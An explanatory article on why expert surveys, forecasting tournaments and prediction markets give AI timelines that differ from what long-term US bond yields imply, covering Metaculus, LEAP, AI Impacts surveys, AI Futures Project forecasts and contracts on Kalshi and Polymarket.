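# Why expert forecasters and financial markets disagree about AI timelines

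## What is the disagreement, and between whom?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or influence, usually given as a date or as the probability of reaching that level by a date. Many of the people who follow the technology most closely now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across a broad range of tasks, around the end of this decade. In early December 2026, the pooled estimate from about 1,900 people who had answered *When will the first general AI system be devised* on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was 15 April 2030.

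Investors in long-term US government bonds show no sign of expecting an upheaval on that schedule. Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026) reports that ten-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds yielded 2.95% a year above inflation on 3 December 2026. In August the Treasury sold thirty-year inflation-protected bonds at 2.973%, the highest rate in nearly 25 years, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). These rates are high for recent times but below the 1998–2001 peak of 4.40%, according to figures in Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026).

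Economic theory links AI forecasts to interest rates. People who expect to be either much richer or dead soon have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher interest rates to attract their money. If most investors expected AI to bring either outcome within a decade or two, long-term rates should be well above 3%.

### What each kind of evidence measures

A survey records stated beliefs. AI researchers say when they think machines will outperform people, and they face no penalty if they turn out to be wrong. Forecasting tournaments also collect stated beliefs, but the organisers score the answers against what happens, and they often recruit superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions. Scoring gives participants a reason to be careful, but a weaker one when the question is about 2045, since nobody can score the answers until then.

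A typical prediction market contract pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. The price is a rougher guide to probability for distant events, because traders who lock up money for ten years also want to be paid for the wait.

Treasury bond prices are only indirect evidence of what investors believe about AI. They depend on beliefs about future growth, but also on investors' dislike of risk, their time preference (how much they would rather have money now than later) and the supply of bonds. Stock prices depend on all of these and on which companies investors expect to earn the profits. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, whose 2023 essay on AI and interest rates shaped much of this debate, consider stocks a poor guide to timelines. A chipmaker's shares can rise on hopes that AI will go well, but its share price doesn't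 show how likely investors think it is that AI kills everyone. Even AI that goes well could lower share prices by raising interest rates, which would make future profits worth less today.

Company investment reflects managers' judgment about what will pay off. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold almost $220 billion of bonds in 2026 by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Spending on that scale shows that managers expect a good return or fear falling behind a rival. AI would have to achieve much less to earn a good return than to cause a new Industrial Revolution.

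Surveys and markets also weight people's views differently. Every respondent counts equally in a survey, while asset prices, in Chow and colleagues' rough description, reflect an average of investors' views weighted by wealth. A thousand convinced researchers with ordinary savings could therefore dominate a survey without moving the Treasury market.

### AGI, transformative AI and the median forecast

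AGI refers to what a system can do, while transformative AI refers to AI that changes the economy or human prospects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In the literature on interest rates, transformative AI means AI that leads to either human extinction or explosive growth, which is economic growth of roughly 30% a year. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, described this benchmark as a tenfold speed-up. An economy that grows 2% a year doubles in 35 years and is 22% larger after ten. At 30% a year, it doubles in under three years and is nearly fourteen times its starting size after ten.

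A forecaster can expect AGI soon and transformative AI late or never, depending largely on how the question defines AGI. The Metaculus definition has four parts, one of which requires robotic skills. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by a careers-advice charity, criticises the definition as both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind other abilities, so an AI that could do most office work might still fail the test. But a system could also pass without being able to do most remote jobs or help to automate science, because nothing in the definition covers long projects or new scientific ideas. The Metaculus question would then resolve when forecasters expected, but economic growth might hardly change. Someone could therefore forecast AGI for 2030 on this definition and consistently buy a thirty-year bond at 3%.

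Most timelines are medians. One person's median is the date by which that person thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. A group's median is the middle answer when its members' answers are put in order. Neither is a prediction that the event will happen in that year, and the spread around it can be wide. In a 2023 survey of thousands of published AI researchers, summarised by 80,000 Hours, the typical respondent gave a 25% chance that machines would beat humans at every task by the early 2030s and a 50% chance by 2047.

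A bond yield reflects every scenario that investors think possible, rather than a median forecast. Each scenario is weighted by its probability and by how much an extra dollar would be worth to investors in that scenario. A modest chance of upheaval before the bond matures should therefore have some effect on its price, even though the median date is later.

### Bond prices, real interest rates and efficient markets

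A bond is a promise of fixed payments, and its yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and keeps it to the end. Because the payments do not change, a lower price means a higher yield. For example, a bond that pays $100 in ten years and nothing before then yields 2.95% a year at a price of $74.77. If buyers demand 4%, the price falls to $67.56, and whoever already owns the bond loses about a tenth of its value. The loss is greater on longer bonds. A rise in yield from 3% to 4% reduces the value of a thirty-year bond of this type by a quarter. A person who foresees higher interest rates can therefore profit by betting against long bonds.

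The real interest rate is a bond's yield minus expected inflation. Economists usually have to estimate expected inflation, but they don't need to for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), US government bonds whose principal rises with consumer prices. The yield on TIPS is already a return above inflation. On 3 December the ordinary ten-year Treasury note yielded 5.08%, compared with 2.95% for TIPS. Lange explains that this gap of a little over two percentage points is roughly the average inflation investors expect over the decade. Chow and colleagues point out that TIPS yields also include compensation for risk and for the difficulty of trading the bonds, but they use the unadjusted yields because the alternatives are worse.

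The argument about AI relies on only a modest form of the efficient market hypothesis, in which prices are hard to beat with public information. If a published fact showed that a bond was too expensive, traders would sell it until the price fell. Prices can still prove wrong in hindsight. In autumn 2021 Britain sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. Ignoring the small interest payments, buyers paid about £337 in purchasing power for each £100 they would get back after fifty years. Real yields then rose across the rich world, and those buyers did badly. Under the hypothesis, a newspaper reader in 2021 had no reliable way to know that this would happen.

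Applied to AI, this argument challenges anyone with short timelines. Model releases, benchmark scores and the Metaculus estimate are all public, so professional investors can see them too.

### Three camps

The labels "experts" and "markets" suggest two sides, but the beliefs fall into at least three groups.

AI companies and AI-focused forecasters expect fast gains in capability, and many of them expect enormous effects. The company leaders whom 80,000 Hours reviewed predicted AGI within two to five years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's November 2026 update, which Metaculus links to, is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a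 runaway process in which AI systems improve AI. Halperin said in the Mercatus Center interview that his friends in San Francisco expect either untold prosperity or the death of the species very soon. He added that they act on this belief with their careers and with tens of billions of dollars.

Some people with relevant expertise fall outside this camp. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave much later dates than the company leaders, and a panel of superforecasters in 2022 didn't expect the chance of AGI having arrived to reach even 25% until the late 2040s. Both groups answered before most of the recent progress, so their current views may well be closer to the first camp's.

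Most economists take AI seriously but still forecast growth close to normal. In estimates for the United States collected by KfW (2026), the German state development bank, the Dallas Federal Reserve and Goldman Sachs both put AI's contribution to growth at about 0.3 percentage points a year. Added to 2% growth, that would make the economy about 3% larger after a decade than it would otherwise be. The first camp's boldest scenario would make it more than eleven times larger. The economist Halperin, for example, finds a boom like the late 1990s plausible and would call 5% growth astounding, but believes that a far greater acceleration is possible in the long run if machines take over nearly all human work.

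Bond investors are the third group, and their beliefs have to be inferred from prices. A real yield near 3% fits the economists' forecasts much better than it fits explosive growth. But the monthly average real yield on thirty-year Treasury bonds rose from −0.44% in November 2021 to 2.73% in May 2026, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, a Federal Reserve data series. Some analysts think AI contributed to the latest part of that rise. *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) reported that view from a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank.

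Strategists at the Dutch bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, and some 70% of that fifth to expected productivity gains, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). Clark Center Forum's *What is Driving Up Yields?* (2026) reports that the ordinary ten-year yield rose from about 4.3% early in 2026 to just over 5.3% in October. If ING's estimates apply to that whole rise, expected productivity gains from AI added around 14 basis points, or 0.14 percentage points.

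In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) doubts that AI explains the rise in long-term yields. Yields barely moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November, and he concludes that government deficits have been pushing them up. His test covers one week and bears mostly on the claim that borrowing by AI companies drives yields. Investors could have sold AI shares that week over a near-term concern, such as data center permits, and still expected the same growth in the 2040s. Even ING, which attributes more of the rise to AI, puts the effect of expected productivity at a fraction of a percentage point, consistent with the economists' forecasts.

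### Long timelines or inefficient markets

The thirty-year real interest rate ended 2022 at 1.6%. In 2023, Chow and colleagues described two ways to interpret the conflict between this rate and short AI timelines. If markets had weighed the evidence well, transformative AI was unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years, and people with short timelines should lengthen them. Otherwise, markets were badly underestimating AI, and real interest rates were too low.

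If the second reading is right and rates are too low, investors can earn unusual returns by betting that they will rise, and philanthropists who fear AI can borrow cheaply now to pay for safety work. The essay estimated, to within an order of magnitude, that $1 trillion was available in the US Treasury market alone. Anyone who accepts this reading needs to explain why others have not taken that money. The essay leaned towards trusting markets, and expressed most confidence in the narrower conclusion that prices ruled out timelines of under ten years. It presented its argument as one model to weigh among several, with the advantage that it does not depend on any detailed theory of how AI will develop.

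The thirty-year real rate has nearly doubled since then, so the bet on rising rates would have made money. This only weakly supports the second reading, because deficits, inflation and central bank policy could also explain the rise. In March 2026, with the rate at 2.75%, Halperin attributed most of the increase since the pandemic to monetary policy and the fight against inflation. He still saw no sign in prices of strong confidence in transformative AI.

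Both readings assume that investors who believed in transformative AI would push real rates up, and that investors and forecasters have the same event in mind. Either assumption could fail. Forecasters may be right about AGI and investors right about growth, if AGI does not bring faster growth. Investors might also expect a transformation and save more because they fear for their jobs or hope to own part of the new economy, and that extra saving would hold rates down. Or the market might be wrong, and informed traders might see the error but be unable to afford to correct it, because the bet could lose money for years before it pays. The people with the shortest timelines may also own too little wealth to move the world's largest bond market.

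## When do expert surveys and forecasting tournaments expect advanced AI?

Experts who answered a detailed question about AGI in spring 2026 typically put its arrival around 2050, two decades after the Metaculus estimate. They belong to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists answer new forecasting questions every month. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May.

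The panel's definition of AGI is demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The benchmark is human performance in 2025, and the system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. It then asked in which year this would happen, if it did.

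The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. The 2050 date makes the experts sound more confident than they are because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the experts' 80% by their chances for each date gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, since the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date.

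These forecasts conflict only mildly with bond prices. The implied chance of AGI is below 20% by 2036, when a ten-year bond bought today matures, and close to 50% by 2056, when a thirty-year bond matures. The higher chance should concern buyers of the thirty-year bond only if AGI of this kind would soon lead to explosive growth or extinction. Forecasters don't expect anything close to explosive growth in the near term. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 survey of five groups, found that the median respondent in every group, including AI company employees, expected the US economy to grow 2.5% a year.

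LEAP's experts gave higher probabilities when asked about AI's effect on society. They used the forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by impact and puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave AI a 24% chance of being at level 9 in 2040 and an 11% chance of being at level 10. The combined 35% is well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implied by their timelines. A few very high answers can raise an average without moving a median, which may explain part of the difference. But AI could also reshape society without beating top professionals at every office job, or well before half the panel agreed that it had.

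Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered in summer 2025, the average expected level on this scale rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

Opinions within the panel vary widely. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) examined the earlier rounds and found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Knowing which expert to trust would therefore remove only about half of the doubt. They also found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' predictions.

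The panel's timelines may already be outdated. In the same round, the panel also predicted results on a benchmark run by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. The benchmark estimates an AI's time horizon, which is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The median expert expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

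### AI researchers since 2016

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the longest series of surveys of AI researchers. It contacts people who have published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that 352 researchers answered in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds. The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to consider whether this was feasible, even if no one adopted it, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A separate question was about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every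 occupation better and more cheaply than people.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. For all tasks, that year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. For all occupations, it was 2136, 2164 and 2116, respectively.

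The forecast date also depends on how the answers are summarized. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the original paper on the 2016 round, lists a median answer of 100 years for a 50% chance of full automation, or 2116. That is twenty years earlier than the date from the averaged curve.

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for all tasks moved one year earlier. It then moved 13 years earlier in just over a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2023 respondents saw a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027, but according to 80,000 Hours, their median estimate of the chance that AI could do their own job as AI researchers by 2033 was 5%.

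Respondents were also unsure how quickly the world would change after high-level machine intelligence arrived. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would accelerate dramatically within two years of its arrival, and an 80% chance within thirty. The median respondent also gave an "even chance" to the argument that AI systems doing AI research would speed up progress more than tenfold in under five years. An investor who shared these views would expect any upheaval to begin well after 2047, beyond the life of most bonds on sale in 2023.

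AI Impacts summed up the 2024 results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Even that round came before the progress of 2025 and 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cautions that the samples may also overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field, although Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates.

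### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether argument could bring participants' forecasts closer together. It ran for four months, until 31 October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally reviewed the reasoning of another mixed team. The organisers rewarded accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

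For the AGI question, forecasters estimated the probability that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would say that AGI existed by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. Like LEAP's question, it relies on people for the final judgment, which avoids having to write a test for AGI decades in advance. The late AGI dates that superforecasters gave in 2022 come from their answers to this question.

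The two groups disagreed most about how dangerous AI is. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. Months of discussion and the prospect of prizes barely narrowed the gap.

One likely reason is that nothing happened during the tournament to show who was right. Four months was too short to test most forecasts about AI progress, let alone forecasts about 2100. Each side also had reasons to discount the other's views. The superforecasters had good records, but mostly on geopolitics and economics. The experts knew the subject, but their predictions had rarely been scored, and they had chosen to work on these risks partly because they took them seriously.

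By spring 2026 the two groups' timelines were much closer, and LEAP's superforecasters gave a slightly earlier date for AGI than its experts did. The comparison is rough because the panels and questions differ, but three and a half years of new AI models seem to have changed superforecasters' minds more than the debate did.

### Company leaders and the AI Futures Project

Leaders of AI companies expect AGI much sooner. The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (2026) reported in October that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, so by 2028 or 2029. Hassabis sets a high standard for AGI, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested testing whether an AI given only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity.

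Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, uses a lower bar that he calls "Minimal AGI", meaning an AI that can do the kinds of cognitive task that people can typically do. On 25 November he provisionally put the chance of this before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

Many people at these companies share their leaders' expectations. In *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Sacher, Cotter and colleagues compared the views of US adults with those of staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They found that 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while 5% of US workers thought so about their own jobs.

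In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and judged company leaders only a little too optimistic, even though they have an interest in sounding confident.

The AI Futures Project expects AI to advance even faster, and it publishes its reasoning. In August 2026 its preferred method relied on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that uplift was 2 and that the part above 1 was doubling every five months. He expected AI to reach the group's Automated Coder milestone once uplift was 20. The part above 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so he would expect the milestone in May 2028.

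The forecast date depends heavily on the doubling time. Surveys of Anthropic staff imply a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. The forecasters suspect that the staff overestimate their own uplift, and Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time partly out of respect for colleagues who believed progress was slower.

An earlier version of the group's model relied on METR's time horizons and was even more fragile. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised that version's 33 parameters. One of them, which sets whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has eight parameters and produces the date in the paper's title.

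Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the project's latest forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. They all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027. At that point, an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. This milestone requires at least as much ability as LEAP's AGI, though it sets no limit on cost. LEAP's experts implied only a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

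The main reason for the change was METR's new estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the use of AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

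They then used several methods to predict when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. The median dates ran from February 2027, for a version of their full model restricted to match METR's estimate, to mid-2028, for a simple extrapolation of staff reports about their own productivity. Most of the methods draw on the same recent burst of progress at one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data. METR also said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. A speed-up of only 1.3 times would remove much of the case for 2027.

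The project's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. Lifland's median date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI moved from 2033 to 2035 between July 2025 and January 2026. In November 2026, he gave it at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028.

Discussion alone had not produced agreement even within this small group. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project's August post, a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not moved closer together. Lifland called this "somewhat concerning". By November both expected the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, mostly because of METR's new estimate.

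### How the wording changes the date

The forecasts below refer to different events and come from different years.

| Source | Event | Median or stated forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 25% chance only in the late 2040s | October 2022 |
| Grace and colleagues | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | October 2023 |
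| Grace and colleagues | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 | October 2023 |
| METR | AI automates 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 | February 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats top-decile professionals in non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 (80% likely) | April–May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Same | 2047, if before 2100 (80% likely) | April–May 2026 |
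| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 | October 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers alone beat the best human team without AI | 2027 | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Legg | AI does the cognitive tasks people typically can | 65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 |

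Some of the spread comes from the format of the question. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how many years would pass before the chance of a milestone reached 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half how likely the milestone was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In the 2023 survey, the first group put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2040, and the second group by 2057. The first group also gave earlier dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

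Both groups were random samples of the same researchers, so the 17-year gap cannot be due to a difference in knowledge. The numbers in the question may have influenced their answers. Someone who sees "50 years" may take it as a hint that such a long wait is reasonable and hesitate to give shorter periods a high probability. The published date of 2047 combines the answers to both versions of the question.

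Differences in question format could also explain some of the superforecasters' apparent change of mind between 2022 and 2026. The 2022 tournament asked for probabilities by fixed years, a format that produced later dates in the AI Impacts surveys, while LEAP asked for a year.

The gap between tasks and occupations is far larger and harder to defend. It was 69 years in 2023 and more than 60 years in all three rounds from 2016 to 2023. The two dates should be close, because occupations are made up of tasks, and if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation they could not do.

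Grace and colleagues do not know why the questions about tasks and occupations produced different answers. Respondents may see a job as more than the tasks it contains. The questions also had different preambles. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. That exercise draws attention to the hardest cases. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

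A third method in the same survey supports the earlier date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Projecting that pace forward gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 years for all occupations. Still, the task and occupation questions were so similar that, with answers seven decades apart, many respondents probably had no firm view about full automation and were forming one as they filled in the survey.

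The forecasts also depend on different assumptions. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, and LEAP's median dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Bond investors have to allow for a war, a pause in AI development or strict regulation, any of which could delay AGI beyond the life of the bond. An investor who accepts all of the AI Futures Project's technical argument could still give a lower probability of AGI before 2028 if they think governments may step in.

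## What do prediction markets and forecasting sites say?

Forecasters and traders on public websites expect AGI sooner than the expert panel does, though generally not as soon as AI company leaders. The sites differ in what people risk by being wrong. Metaculus forecasters risk only their reputation. AI Impacts explains that the site tracks each person's record and gives some people's predictions more weight when it combines them. Traders on Manifold bet with mana, a play currency that they can buy or donate to charity but can't cash out. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest prediction markets, use real money. Their main AGI contracts pay out if a company announces that it has built AGI, even if the announcement is false.

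### Two Metaculus questions

Metaculus has separate questions about a "weakly general" AI system and a "general" one. On 26 October 2026, the median date for the weaker system was 3 September 2027, with an interquartile range (the middle half of the probability) from September 2026 to November 2029. The median for the general system was 8 November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. By early December, the median for the general system had moved almost seven months earlier, to 15 April 2030.

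In both questions, a single system has to pass four tests. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, an AI safety explainer, lists the tests for the weaker system. Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* summarises the tests for the general system. Each set includes a Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations with a human and a machine and try to tell which is which.

| Type of test | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
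|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Convince judges that the human is the AI, the standard for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a long Turing test in which well-informed judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge | Score 90% on a Winograd Schema test, whose multiple-choice questions require knowledge of the world | Score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, an academic benchmark |
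| Technical skill | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | Solve 90% of the problems in APPS, a coding benchmark, at the first attempt |
| Play or robotics | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with under 100 hours of play | Assemble a model car from the instructions a human would get |

The weaker tests are easy for "a typical college-educated human", in the explainer's words, and the mathematics is easy for current models too. But the Turing test requires a system to pose as a person, and AI companies train their chatbots not to do that. The SAT test also excludes any system that trained on ten or more SAT papers, and companies rarely publish enough about their training data to show whether a system did. A system could therefore have all the required abilities for years before anyone showed that it met the conditions.

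This may be why Metaculus showed a 25% chance of the weaker system arriving before 23 September 2026, even though that date had already passed. Some forecasters probably thought that a qualifying system existed but had not yet been shown to qualify. Others may not have updated old forecasts.

The robotics test seems to delay the other date. A third Metaculus question asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will appear, and the median answer in October was 28 months. Counting from September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the October median for an AI that can also build a model car. Adding medians is only a rough check, especially since just 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, but it suggests that many forecasters expect superintelligent AI before any AI passes all four tests.

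The median forecast for general AI has moved decades earlier since 2020, when it was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a blog post, already gave a forecast of 2035–2040, though possibly for a question with easier criteria. The median was around 2031 by early 2025, rose to 2033 in February 2026, and fell to 2030 by the end of that year. These recent changes are small compared with the interquartile range, which covered more than eight years in October.

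### Manifold's play-money markets

In Manifold's *AGI When?*, about 1,100 traders have bet on the year an AI will be able to pass a demanding Turing test. They have in mind hours-long interviews judged by experts. One trader pointed to an experiment in which participants mistook GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model told to act human, for the real person 73% of the time. Another replied that those conversations lasted only five minutes.

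The Manifold market's headline date in May 2026 was 2046. This is an average of the possible years, weighted by their probabilities, though readers could easily mistake it for a median. When the headline date was 2031, one trader added up the yearly probabilities and found a 62% chance by the end of 2029, so the median was 2029 or earlier.

The 2046 figure is hard to reconcile with another Manifold market, which covers a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor on whether an AI will pass a similar test by 2029. Long Bets, a site for public wagers, hosts the bet. In June 2026 Manifold's traders put the chance that an AI will pass by then at 54%, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a page listing one user's markets. The last option in *AGI When?* is 2049, which also covers every later year. If 54% of the probability fell by 2029 and the rest on 2049, the average would be 2038 at the latest.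 An average of 2046 allows at most about a 15% chance by 2029.

The two tests differ too little to explain the gap between 54% and 15%. Traders with real money at stake could profit from that gap by betting on the earlier dates in one market and against them in the other, but mana gives them less reason to do so. The Information reported in late 2025 that Manifold traders saw an even chance of AGI arriving before 2036, which is another reason to treat the site's figures as rough.

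### Real-money contracts on announcements

Kalshi's broadest AGI contract pays out if any company officially announces that it has achieved AGI. In June 2026, traders put the chance at 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031, according to *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a page by Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that lists the contract. Another Kalshi contract covers only OpenAI. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* shows that April prices implied a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

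The broader contract requires the company to say explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. "AGI-like", "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" do not count. The company does not have to define AGI, pass a test or convince anyone else, so a chief executive with a product to sell could trigger the payout by using a loose definition. The contract would not pay out if a cautious company built a system that beats people at every task but never called it AGI.

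This probably explains why Kalshi's traders expected an announcement sooner than Metaculus forecasters expected a system to pass all four tests. Kalshi's prices also don't conflict with bond yields, because an announcement would not by itself change economic growth.

The later Kalshi prices look odd. They imply that if no company has announced AGI by the start of 2029, the chance of an announcement during that year is 19% (7 points out of the remaining 36). For 2030 the same calculation gives only 7%, although AI would presumably be better by then. Traders might reason that a company still silent in 2030 has decided to avoid the term. A simpler explanation is that few people trade the distant dates carefully.

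The contract's rules also bar anyone with material non-public information from trading. That is fair to other traders, but it excludes the people who would know most about a coming announcement.

### How little money is at stake

Polymarket ran a contract on whether OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of 2025. It attracted 1,000 traders and $358,000 of trading, according to Struct, a site that tracks such contracts, and "yes" shares ended up selling for a tenth of a cent. By comparison, The Information reported that bets on a single OpenAI model release had reached nearly $10 million in late 2025. Traders seem to prefer AI questions that are settled within weeks.

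Even a concrete financial question can attract little money. In Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, traders bet on what the AI company will be worth when it first sells shares to the public. The market opened on 19 August 2026 and had $319,365 of trading by 4 November, or about $4,100 a day, although traders thought the company would probably be worth more than $1.5 trillion.

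With so few traders, correcting a price is expensive. The most likely range, $1.50–1.75 trillion, had a displayed probability of 65.5%. Buying "yes" cost 68.3 cents and buying "no" cost 37.3 cents, so buying both cost $1.056 and would pay exactly $1. A trader who thought the true probability was between 62.7% and 68.3% would expect to lose money on either side. The displayed probability is therefore uncertain by several points, even before allowing for the wait for payout.

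### The price of waiting

Suppose a contract pays one dollar in four years if AGI has arrived by then, and the true chance is 50%. If a safe investment pays 4% a year, a dollar due in four years is worth 85.5 cents today, and a 50% chance of that dollar is worth about 43 cents. The "no" side is worth the same, so a buyer of both would pay a full dollar for something worth 85.5 cents.

On Polymarket, anyone can split a dollar into one "yes" and one "no" share, or merge a pair back into a dollar, at any time. This keeps the two prices from falling until they add up to 85.5 cents, because a trader could then buy a pair, merge it and make 14.5 cents immediately. The total therefore stays close to a dollar, so at least one side is always too expensive for someone who plans to hold it to the end.

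Informed traders who might correct a price then have reason to stay away. A trader who is sure that the chance is 50% will buy "yes" or "no" only if it costs less than 43 cents, and "no" costs that little only when "yes" is above 57 cents. When "yes" is between 43 and 57 cents, the trader can expect to earn more from a safe investment, so the price can drift within that range. Over ten years, the range widens to 34 to 66 cents. Traders can sell early, but only to someone else who is willing to wait.

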